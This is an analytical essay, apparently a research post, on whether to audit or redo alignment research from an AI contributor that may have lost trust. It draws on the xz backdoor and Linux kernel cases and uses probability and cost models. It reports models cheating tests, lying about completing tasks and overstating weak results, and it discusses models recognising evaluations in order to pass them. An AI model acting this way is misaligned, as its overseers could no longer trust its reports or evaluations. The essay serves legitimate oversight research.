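Researchers disagree about how much conceptual work alignment needs. Carlsmith assumes that the full path to safe superintelligence will need a lot of it, but he is cautiously optimistic that building an AI that can do alignment research as well as the best human experts won't require major conceptual advances. If he is right, an audit of an early AI contributor might cover relatively little work that nobody can test.

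Bowkis and colleagues classify individual tasks, so a single experimental paper can contain several types. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, but people may still be good at judging it. For example, it is hard to specify exactly what makes a picture show a bus, yet almost anyone can tell whether one does. Hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks are the problem, because human judgement of them is also systematically flawed, and developers can't correct the errors by averaging more people's answers.

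They argue that alignment research contains more of these tasks than capabilities research, where researchers can usually measure the property they want to improve. Alignment researchers want to know what a model would do if it could cause serious harm, and they can't safely test this directly. Instead they run honesty tests, study models deliberately trained to misbehave, or look for warning signs in a model's internal activity. Someone then has to judge how much the results reveal about the model the researchers care about.

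Other sciences have recovered from bad judgements of this sort. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a luminiferous aether, until Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 work forced them to give up the idea. An alignment team may not get that chance, because if it wrongly concludes that a model is safe, the model's developers could deploy it before anyone finds the mistake.

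### Why errors in AI research may be harder to spot

People would also make mistakes on these tasks. Bowkis and colleagues argue that an AI's mistakes are likely to be harder to find, and they give five reasons.

The best of the five is the effect of training an agent on human approval. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, of which reviewers would notice 80. Training removes nine-tenths of the noticeable errors and none of the others. The agent now makes 28 errors, but reviewers would still miss 20 of them, so the share they miss rises from 20 per cent to 71 per cent. The work has improved, but an auditor who still expects to catch four errors in five will be far too confident in a clean result. Bowkis and colleagues add that continued training could also make the errors themselves harder to spot.

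AI agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might save a test for scheming, the covert pursuit of a hidden goal, in a file called "scheming_test.py". If the model under test can see the file name, the name reveals the test's purpose. Few reviewers would check for this because few human researchers would do it. This problem should shrink with experience, at least for simple cases, because a reviewer who has seen the mistake once can search for it in other work.

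Checking also gets harder when there are many papers to review. The measured correlations between models' errors suggest that research from related models is likely to contain related mistakes, and AI agents can produce a great deal of research. Ten papers form 45 pairs that might share a hidden weakness, and 1,000 papers form 499,500. Reviewers under pressure to get through so much work are also likely to read it less carefully.

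The last reason is the most speculative. Research on very advanced AI might depend on concepts that people can't follow, in which case even the most careful human reviewer couldn't find an error.

There is good evidence that current models do unreliable work. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29 per cent of samples. They concede that many such errors are currently fairly easy to catch. They argue that errors in AI research are harder to find than those in human research, but offer no direct comparison of the two.

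### How ten sound papers can support a false assessment

An auditor could check every paper correctly and still approve a false conclusion, because errors can arise when someone combines the papers into an overall safety assessment. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model is not scheming, but all assume the same theory of what drives a model's behaviour. If that theory is wrong, all ten papers could be unreliable, though Bowkis and colleagues give no figures for how much this would weaken the combined evidence.

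Suppose each paper reports a different test that a safe model always passes and an unsafe one passes half the time. Each pass then doubles the odds that the model is safe. If the odds start even, ten independent passes raise them to 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1.

Now suppose that all ten papers assume the model can't tell when someone is testing it, and that this assumption is 80 per cent likely to be true. If it is false, an unsafe model recognises every test and behaves well, so the results look the same for safe and unsafe models. To keep the calculation simple, assume also that a safe model is equally likely to produce this evidence whether or not the shared assumption holds. The odds are then

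1 / (0.8 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.2) ≈ 5,

or about 5 to 1. The chance that the model is unsafe is therefore about one in six, when the developers thought it was about one in a thousand.

| Number of papers | Odds of safety if the papers are independent | Odds of safety if all rest on one assumption that is 80% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 4.4 to 1 |
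| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 5.0 to 1 |
| 20 | about 1 million to 1 | 5.0 to 1 |

Further papers of the same type can't raise the odds above 5 to 1, because they provide no evidence about the case where the assumption is false. The ten passes should lower developers' confidence in the assumption from 80 to about 67 per cent, since a model that recognises tests would pass them all whether it was safe or not.

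The result depends on the simplifying assumption. If ten passes were half as likely when the shared assumption was false, for safe and unsafe models alike, the odds would be about 9 to 1, which is better than 5 to 1 but far below 1,024 to 1.

A line-by-line audit of the ten papers could miss all of this. The code may run, the statistics may be correct and every paper may state its assumption openly, so the auditor could mark all ten "OK". The mistake was to multiply the results as if they were independent. The parts of the xz backdoor also looked less suspicious separately than together, but anyone could run the assembled library and time a login, whereas developers can't run a safety assessment to test whether it is true.

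An auditor could look for shared assumptions by mapping which claims depend on which. Bowkis and colleagues mention that specialists in safety cases have already proposed Bayesian belief networks, which attach probabilities to such a map. This works for dependencies that someone has identified. Comparing the papers two at a time could miss others, because groups of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated. The dependencies can also change. If a new model learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that had excluded that possibility would become unreliable at once.

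### Benchmarks, proofs and open-ended research

Three works from 2026 show how AI research fares when people can check it by benchmark, by formal proof, or only by expert judgement.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August) describes the Anthropic project whose automated researchers outperformed 28 human researchers. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, proposed ways of training small models to reduce each of ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. A separate program then scored the trained models on three to five benchmarks per failure, without showing the agents the test questions.

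The agents made progress on all ten failures. For each failure, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents didn't know about.

Even here, some of the checking depended on human judgement or related models. People chose the benchmarks and inspected about 25 examples from each before accepting it. A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent, and none of those became the reported method for any failure. But the monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed the same things the agents tended to miss. The best methods all lowered the models' scores for following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the failures. These drops were within the study's margins of error, so the methods passed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this check could rule out only a collapse in ability, and that their results may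 not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. OpenAI warns that some of the results without one could contain problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

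Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript, along with a construction that two others used. OpenAI withdrew all three within a day and revised 14 more. This resembles removing a bad commit, because once someone had found the error, OpenAI could identify which papers depended on it.

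Many of the remaining manuscripts still need human readers. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of them to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, that he thought seven were relevant, and that only one had a Lean verification. A computer can confirm that a proof is valid, but people still have to decide whether the result is new or interesting.

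Readers also have to confirm that the computer checked the right thing. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, together with a Lean version. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code did not correspond to the written proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Even so, the computer check gave readers no assurance about the argument in the paper.

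Open-ended research is harder to judge than benchmarks or proofs. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions from two unpublished papers on AI. The agents had six days, $3,000 in API credits for each question and access to the web. They did all the engineering without human help. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

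The agents proposed ideas close to those of the original authors, then dismissed them after testing on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. They presented the weak negative results as real findings. GPT-5.6 Sol, a different model, failed in much the same ways when Kirgis and colleagues used it to repeat one of the projects.

The flaws were not well hidden, which is partly good news for an audit. While working, the agents had sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts. The AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. AI auditors could therefore be useful on this type of research, at least when the problems are this plain.

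The human reviewers had unusual advantages, though, having spent months on the same questions and then days on the reviews. Because reviewing took so long, the study covers only two papers. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Ordinary peer review is much less consistent. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Kirgis and colleagues note that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun.

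None of these projects tested conceptual alignment research in Carlsmith's sense. The questions in the Kirgis study were open-ended, but the original authors could compare the agents' answers with their own experimental results. Auditors of a conceptual argument would have no experimental results to check it against.

### Judging an argument without trusting its author

A defender of the audit could reply that arguments should be easier to check than code, because their premises and steps have to be on the page. No reviewer could read the hostile code in the xz test files, but a reader who can't follow a step in an argument can refuse to accept it. The author's honesty doesn't matter if the conclusion follows from true premises.

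This reply works well for proofs. OpenAI gave its model roughly 4,000 problems and published results for only some of them. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems the model couldn't solve, but a correct proof is still correct no matter how many other attempts failed.

Selection weakens an argument far more when the argument rests on evidence. Suppose the contributor in the earlier example ran 20 independent tests and wrote up only ten that the model passed. An unsafe model that passes each test half the time would pass at least ten of the 20 about 59 per cent of the time. The ten reported passes therefore support odds of only 1.7 to 1, not 1,024 to 1, even if no assumption connects the tests. A reader who had only the ten papers couldn't tell whether the contributor had left out other tests.

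Complete logs would show the other ten tests. Chen and colleagues also made their agents write a short paper on each method before they saw any results, and did not let them change it afterwards, so the agents couldn't invent a rationale to fit the outcome.

Logs help less when the contributor has left out an alternative explanation or never considered it. Suppose the contributor reports that a model's deception score fell after training, shows that the training data included none of the test questions, and concludes that the model has become more honest. A reader could accept both findings and never consider that the model may have learned to recognise tests. Litvak's AI reviewers also had difficulty with omissions. Someone who had already worked on the question would be more likely to notice the gap, as the original authors did in the Kirgis study. Developers could ask researchers to work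 out their own answer before reading the contributor's, but that is close to redoing the research.

Readers also rely on their beliefs about an author more than they may realise. Carlsmith describes a detective who believes a suspect's alibi partly because it is so detailed and consistent, and the suspect doesn't seem capable of inventing it. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence if the suspect were superintelligent. Similarly, an auditor may find a long, coherent argument convincing because a careless or dishonest person could hardly have produced it, even though an AI might do so easily.

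An AI contributor's influence is hardest to remove from the auditors themselves. After working with it for a year, they may have adopted its concepts and its standards for good evidence. Suppose it introduced a measure of honesty that the whole team now uses. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a flaw in such a measure would pass into all later research that tried to improve scores on it. Auditors who checked that research against the same measure would find nothing wrong. Collin could remove ifunc from xz Utils, but withdrawing a paper doesn't make its readers forget the idea. Researchers from outside the team could judge the measure more independently, though they would know less about the work.

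The reply therefore holds for checking whether a conclusion follows from its premises. It is much weaker for checking whether the author left out something that would have changed the reader's mind, and conceptual questions often depend on such omissions.

### Whether debate or decomposition would help

Scalable oversight methods use AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge well alone. One method, decomposition, divides a difficult question into easier ones and combines the answers. Another is debate between two AI models, where the judge may have to decide only one crucial step. Debate looks especially promising against omissions, because the opposing model has a reason to mention a missing experiment or neglected explanation. The judge still has to weigh what was left out, but without having to think of it first.

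Debate can expose an omission only if the opposing model can detect it. If both debaters share the author's blind spot, neither will bring it up.

Bowkis and colleagues also worry that some of the smaller questions will still require difficult judgement. To assess a safety claim, for example, a judge might have to decide how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to the model that developers want to release. Experts could disagree about that as much as about the original claim. Decomposition would still be worthwhile if people judged the smaller questions more accurately than the large one, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question whether they would for the alignment tasks that matter most.

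Their other doubt is about how to combine the answers. Debate was designed to break a claim into a deductive argument, in which the conclusion follows if every step is true, but a safety assessment combines probabilities that may depend on one another. If ten judges each examined one of the ten papers and correctly reported that its result doubled the odds, multiplying their answers would give 1,024 to 1 whether or not the results were independent.

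A good debater could help the judge find the right question by pointing out the shared assumption. The judge would then have to decide how likely that assumption was, which might still be a conceptual question. The odds of safety depend heavily on the answer. They are about 5 to 1 if the assumption is 80 per cent likely, but about 91 to 1 if it is 99 per cent likely.

Carlsmith is also unsure how far these methods can go. He doubts that a large team of untrained online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if the task were split into small pieces and AIs debated the relevant points. But he thinks alignment research at the level of top human experts should be substantially easier to judge than research far beyond that level. An audit of an early AI contributor would probably involve work at or below the level of top human experts.

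Bowkis and colleagues also consider training AI agents on tasks that people can judge and hoping that the skill carries over to tasks they can't. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then design better ones. But if those tests don't measure honesty, the agent may learn the wrong thing, and its developers have no direct way to find out. Auditors who used such an agent would have to trust its judgement on questions where they couldn't check it.

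Researchers can at least test some of these methods on questions whose answers they know. Carlsmith suggests putting subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, finding people who miss them, and measuring whether those people do better with AI help. Bowkis and colleagues propose having an AI hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with AI assistance, tries to find them. This would resemble a retrospective audit, except that the organisers would know how many errors the auditors had missed.

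## Whether to audit suspect work or discard it and start again

If tests like these showed that auditors miss too many errors, developers could discard the AI contributor's work, go back to the last state they trusted and redo the research. Linux distributions faced a similar choice in the days after Freund's disclosure.

### How far back to go

Debian's security team had already gone back to version 5.4.5 on 28 March 2024. Ubuntu published the same code in its development release two days later, according to Launchpad, Ubuntu's package management site. This removed the known backdoor but not all of Tan's work. The xz change log distributed with DragonFly BSD, another operating system, lists Tan's commits raising the version number to 5.4.5 and writing the release notes.

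Debian's developers were still unsure how much the backdoor had affected after they reverted the package. In Debian's mailing-list thread *Re: xz backdoor* (2024), one participant wrote that the big open question was what the backdoor did, because developers could narrow the list of affected systems only if it attacked SSH servers alone. Salvatore Bonaccorso, who had uploaded the reverted package, called it an emergency stop-gap in Debian's *consider downgrading xz-utils further*. He did not know whether Tan had made changes in earlier versions to prepare for the backdoor. Gentoo, another distribution, had gone back to 5.4.2, and Bonaccorso was reading the commits between 5.4.2 and 5.4.5 to see whether Debian should do the same. A developer on the mailing list of GNU Guix (2024) also worried that an attacker with a maintainer's account could have tampered with much more than the latest release.

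jpluimers (2024), in *XZ 5.6.x are backdoored and present in many systems*, quotes a Debian bug report that went further and requested a version with none of the attacker's changes. It suggested 5.3.1, with later security fixes added back. The reply was that at least three packages, including dpkg, the program that installs Debian's packages, relied on features xz had gained since 5.3.1.

OpenCSW, which packages software for Solaris, chose its version of xz based on who had worked on it. On 2 April, idogan23 (2024) recorded in *SF.net SVN* a return to 5.2.9, "the last release before Jia Tan appeared". That boundary is debatable, because Tan had been sending patches since October 2021.

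Debian stayed on 5.4.5 until it took Collin's clean release in June. It had labelled the interim package 5.6.1+really5.4.5-1, as Ubuntu's *Sync xz-utils 5.6.1-1 (main) from Debian unstable (main)* records, so other software could mistake it for a version with the features introduced in 5.6.0. Even this brief revert caused some extra work, because Debian had to correct its dependency information in July.

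Going back gave the distributions time, but Collin still had to decide what the next release would contain. He kept the code he had reviewed. There was some discussion of jumping to version 5.8.0, but according to Tukaani, releasing 5.6.2 as a "cleanup step" seemed clearer.

Collin's review notes show roughly what would have been lost by discarding Tan's work. Collin had written most of the RISC-V code himself, so removing every commit in Tan's name would have removed some of Collin's work too. The changes he approved also included an overflow check, two missing initial values and a fix for a very old bug in the Windows version. He even kept one change from January 2024 that, according to Tukaani, does nothing now that the backdoor is gone. He left it in so it would be ready if somebody added proper files along with a program to generate them.

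It took him two months to review commits that had taken sixteen months to write. Reviewing the work probably took much less effort than redoing it would have, though he could have reused many of the ideas.

### The Linux kernel's review of Minnesota patches

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, faced the same choice in 2021. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota had sent them patches under two invented names to study whether deliberately flawed changes could get through review. None of the flawed patches did. Reviewers accepted one patch from the false accounts, but it was correct, because its author had tried to create a flaw and failed after misunderstanding how the kernel handles drivers.

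When more poor patches arrived from the university in April 2021, the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman asked colleagues to stop accepting its work. He then posted 190 reversals, covering as many of its past patches as he could find, according to Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. LWN reported that he listed another 68 that would not be easy to reverse.

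Readers of LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) disagreed about whether this was sensible. One thought a project should immediately revert anything suspicious until someone had cleared it. Another replied that nobody could blindly revert 400 patches. The kernel developer Ted Ts'o explained there that the proposed reversals went through ordinary review, which in effect audited the original patches. If a reviewer found that the original patch was valid, Kroah-Hartman dropped the reversal.

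The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board published the results on 5 May, two weeks after the first reversals. *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (Lu, 2021), the university's reply, quotes the Board's report in full. Developers had re-reviewed 435 commits and found 349 correct. Of the rest, 39 were wrong and still needed fixing, and 25 were wrong but other developers had already dealt with them. The remaining 22 either no longer mattered or predated the research group, except for one that was removed at its author's request.

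Most of the university's patches were meant to fix bugs. If the 190 that Kroah-Hartman first proposed to reverse were typical of the full set, about 150 of them were correct, and removing them would have brought back the bugs they fixed. The board instead planned to reverse the 39 faulty commits and replace them with correct fixes wherever a problem remained.

The board thanked 85 developers for their help, an average of about five commits each. TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'* reports that most of the changes in one of Kroah-Hartman's later sets of fixes came from this review. Some of the 85 had probably accepted the same patches the first time, but they knew different parts of the kernel and are unlikely to have all had the same blind spots. Eighty-five copies of an AI auditor could divide the reading in the same way but be far less independent.

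The kernel developers also suspected a whole institution, which is closer to suspecting a family of models than to suspecting one account. A search for the university's email addresses missed authors who had used other accounts, so board members checked those separately. Lu then pointed out one more address, belonging to a visiting student whose four patches nobody had accepted. The search also returned nine commits from 2006 and 2013 by people unconnected to the research group. Developers who suspect every model in a lineage will probably also miss some relevant work and flag some unrelated work.

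According to the university, its researchers sent all their other patches in good faith. If so, the 39 faulty commits that the review found, 9 per cent of the total, were honest mistakes rather than sabotage, and all of them had already passed review once. A new author would make honest mistakes too, so developers can't assume that redone work is sound.

### The choice as a formula

Let *A* be the cost of auditing the old work and *R* the cost of redoing it. Let *m* be the probability that a serious flaw survives the audit, *r* the probability that the redone work contains one, and *L* the loss that such a flaw would cause. The expected cost is *A* + *mL* for auditing and *R* + *rL* for redoing, so auditing is better when

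(*m* − *r*)*L* < *R* − *A*.

Suppose an audit costs 10 units, redoing the work costs 40 and a flaw in the final work would cost 1,000. Auditing saves 30 units up front, so it is better only if *m* exceeds *r* by less than 30/1,000, or 0.03. If a flaw survives the audit 5 per cent of the time and redone work contains one 3 per cent of the time, the expected cost is 60 for auditing and 70 for redoing the work. If redone work is flawed only 1 per cent of the time, the expected cost of redoing it falls to 50, making it the better choice.

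The margin shrinks as the stakes rise. If the flaw could lead a developer to release a dangerous model and *L* is 100,000, auditing is better only if *m* exceeds *r* by less than 0.0003. The cost of labour then hardly matters, so developers should choose whichever option leaves fewer serious flaws.

Developers are unlikely to know *m* or *r* to within 0.03. Even the best system in Litvak's tests missed 29 of 100 planted errors, and nobody knows how well that figure applies to real errors. The formula is more useful for working out which differences between xz Utils and an AI contributor favour an audit and which favour starting again.

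### What changes for an AI contributor

The table uses invented numbers, with *L* at 1,000 throughout. The last two columns give the expected cost of each option.

| Situation | *A* | *R* | *m* | *r* | Auditing | Redoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 40 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 50 | 60 |
| AI labour makes redoing cheaper | 10 | 15 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 50 | 35 |
| Redoing is cheaper, but the new author shares the old one's blind spots | 10 | 15 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 50 | 55 |
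| As above, and twice as much work is suspect | 20 | 30 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 60 | 70 |
| Redoing is cheaper, but neither version can be tested | 10 | 15 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 130 | 95 |

A large volume of work raises *A*, or raises *m* if the auditors read only part of it. It would also raise *R* if people had to redo everything, but AI labour can replace the work it produced, an option Collin did not have. AI labour also makes auditing cheaper. If both costs in the starting case fell by nine-tenths, the margin would shrink from 0.03 to 0.003. When labour is cheap, the decision depends mainly on *m* and *r*.

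AI auditors that share the contributor's blind spots raise *m*, and a successor from the same lineage raises *r* because it may repeat the contributor's mistakes. That successor is often the model that could redo the work with the fewest resources, so developers may have to choose between a low *R* and a low *r*. An unrelated model of similar ability would keep both low, if developers can find one.

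If developers can't tell where the contributor's influence ends, they have more work to audit and more to redo. They also have Bonaccorso's problem of deciding how far back to go. The last model they fully trust may be an old one that would take much longer to do the research. But if they choose too late a starting point, they could redo everything with data or tools the contributor had already affected.

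For conceptual work, *m* is high because auditors have no test to use. Redone arguments can't be tested either, so redoing the work helps only if the new author is more reliable. A new author is likely to be more reliable if the contributor lost its developers' trust by deceiving them, since an honest author wouldn't write arguments designed to mislead. If the problem was subtle mistakes, another AI trained in a similar way might repeat them. People would probably make different mistakes, but they would take longer.

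Redoing the work also lets developers compare two versions. If the new author answers the same question differently, at least one of the answers is wrong, and the auditors know where to look. Developers have to redo the work and also do some auditing, so this makes most sense for a few results on which a lot depends. Comparing the versions won't reveal a mistake that both authors made.

### Keeping what can be tested

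Developers can audit some parts of the work and discard others. Suppose they divide the original example into work they can test or prove and arguments they can't, and a flaw in either part would cause a separate loss.

| Part | *A* | *R* | *L* | *m* | *r* | Auditing | Redoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, experiments and proofs | 4 | 30 | 300 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 10 | 36 |
| Conceptual arguments | 6 | 10 | 700 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 62 | 38 |

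Auditing everything has an expected cost of 72 and redoing everything 74. If the developers audit the first part and redo the second, the expected cost falls to 48.

Collin kept most of Tan's code but rewrote the parts he disliked, and the kernel developers replaced only the patches that had failed review. In both cases the new code could go where the old code had been.

Research is harder to divide, because people often choose experiments based on an argument. Suppose a contributor argued that models deceive people only when they expect a reward, and then ran 50 experiments that varied the reward. The measurements might all be correct, and the developers could keep them after discarding the argument, but testing a better theory might require entirely different experiments. The example therefore probably overestimates the saving, unless most of the old results are relevant to the new theory.

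### Condensing the work

Bowkis and colleagues propose compactification, which means condensing a body of research into a few new papers. This would lower *A* by giving people less to read. They also expect it to make evidence easier to combine, because an overall safety assessment could rest on fewer papers. But if the original papers all depended on one mistaken assumption, the new ones could easily depend on it too.

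Their score measures how well a second agent can predict the original conclusions from the compact papers. Developers could train models to improve this score, but in an audit, predicting a false conclusion would raise it as much as predicting a true one.

The predicting agent could also make the papers look more complete than they are. If it shares the contributor's assumptions, it may guess the right conclusions even when a paper leaves those assumptions out. Human readers would then never see the assumptions they most needed to question. A predicting agent from another lineage would be less likely to supply the missing assumptions itself.

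Developers could also change the score by asking the agent to use the compact papers to predict the results of new experiments that the contributor had never run. Papers based on false conclusions should then do worse, at least where the mistake affects something measurable. This would not help with purely conceptual arguments, which most need another check.

Compactification might be more valuable before trust is lost. Bowkis and colleagues want agents to do it periodically, partly so that people can keep up with the research. Staff who had read and questioned the compact papers all along would start an audit knowing much more about the work. But Bowkis and colleagues only suggest the idea for future research and report no trials of it.

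### Ideas that outlast the work

One objection to starting again is that the people and models doing the new research may already have learned from the old. A team that has used the contributor's measure of honesty for a year may build the same mistake into a replacement. Discarding the papers would then reduce *r* less than the developers expected.

This is a good reason to doubt that starting again would remove the contributor's influence, but a weaker reason to prefer an audit. The same team would probably carry out the audit and would be just as likely to accept the contributor's assumptions, so the objection raises *m* as well as *r*.

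Developers could give the new work to people who have never read the old papers. The new team would then lack some useful knowledge, such as which approaches had already failed. Suppose that reading the old papers would cut the effort of redoing the work from 40 units to 25 but raise *r* from 0.01 to 0.03. With *L* at 1,000, reading them saves 15 units but adds 20 to the expected loss, so the new team should not read them. With *L* at 500, reading them adds only 10, so the team should read them.

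Finding a model that hasn't learned from the contributor is harder. Developers could use one whose training data predates the contributor, but it would probably be less capable. They could also train a new model without the contributor's papers. Its training data would still include every later paper that adopted the contributor's ideas, including papers by people who didn't know where the ideas came from.

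Withdrawn work also stays available. GNU Guix has a "time machine" that lets users install old versions of software, and the developer who discussed xz on the Guix mailing list considered this the main remaining danger. The manual already had a warning, but the developer thought the program should perhaps also show one when users ran it. A research archive could likewise mark discarded papers and data so that developers can exclude them from future training.

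Deleting the original papers would make it harder to trace which later ideas came from them. Developers who redo the research therefore have good reason to mark the originals clearly, save them for the auditors, and withhold them from the new authors.
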